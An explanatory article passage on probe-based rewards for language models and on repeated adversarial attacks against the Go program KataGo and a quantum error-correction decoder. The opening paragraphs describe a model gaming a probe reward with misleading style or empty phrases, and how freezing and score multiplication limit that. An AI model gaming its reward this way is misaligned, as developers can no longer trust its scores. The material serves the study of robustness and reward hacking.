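In a larger experiment with a better outcome, *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemma-3-12B to correct or withdraw its own false statements, using probes to score each attempt. After 360 steps, the model hallucinated 10% less when writing unaided, and 58% less when a monitor prompted it to reconsider doubtful claims and chose among 32 attempts. It made almost as many factual claims as before, and the reward probes worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's.

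Prasad and colleagues credit part of this to reading the activations from a frozen copy of the original model, which training couldn't alter. In the Countdown experiment, however, the copy was replaced with the latest version of the model each round. Freezing can't prevent every exploit, because the frozen copy still processes the model's text, including any misleading style. Prasad and colleagues also multiplied the probe's score by ratings for clarity and relevance, which may have reduced the reward for empty phrases.

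Yeung and Ramaswamy found that multiplying the probe's score by the answer checker's score prevented the collapse in their setting. A wrong answer could then earn at most 0.1, however high its probe score. This requires a reliable checker, and developers are most tempted to use a probe as the reward when they don't have one.

### Several rounds of Go

Researchers have followed attack and defence through several rounds in the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained programs to defeat KataGo, which plays far better than any human. One early attack exploited how KataGo handled passing, a weakness the researchers could patch by hand, according to their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Another, the cyclic attack, got KataGo to form a ring of stones and misjudge whether the ring was in danger. It won 97% of games, even though amateurs could beat the attacking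 program.

KataGo's developers added cyclic positions to its training games from December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that a version from December 2023 never lost to the original attacker. They then trained the attacker further against this version, using 8% of the computing power used for the defended program, and the attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. It won with a slight variation on the old attack, and still won 65% of games when KataGo searched more deeply before each move.

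A separately trained attacker found a different weakness. It led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rules prevented it from recapturing. This "gift" attack won 91% of games, but became less effective when KataGo searched further ahead. KataGo's developers added examples of both attacks to the training games. Another cyclic attack then beat a version from May 2024 in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched very deeply.

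Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which they trained a defender against the latest attacker and then an attacker against the new defender. Each defender soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it had trained on, with a moderate amount of search. Yet the last attacker won 42% of games against the last defender when that defender searched very deeply. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender used a shallower search but only 4% when it used a deeper one. The defence made attacks harder without ending them, much as adversarial training broadened the adding network's set of frequencies without making it immune.

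The type of failure hardly changed in these rounds. All nine attackers used some form of ring, varying its size, its position and the stones inside it, and people found every variant about equally easy to counter. But the defenders seem to have learned particular shapes instead of the general danger, so a new shape was enough to beat them. People can recognize what many failures have in common without having a way to teach it to the network.

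Attackers don't always return to the same weakness. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* describes an attack on a network trained in a 2025 study to correct errors in quantum computers. After adversarial training, successful attacks at the network's main weak point fell by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339. A retrained attacker then found another weak point, which accounted for most of its successes.

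Tseng and colleagues tested whether KataGo's cyclic weakness came from its convolutional network, which might judge small groups of stones well but fail on large rings. They trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. A cyclic attack adapted to this program won 78% of games. The researchers suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself and may never face an opponent who exploits its weaknesses.
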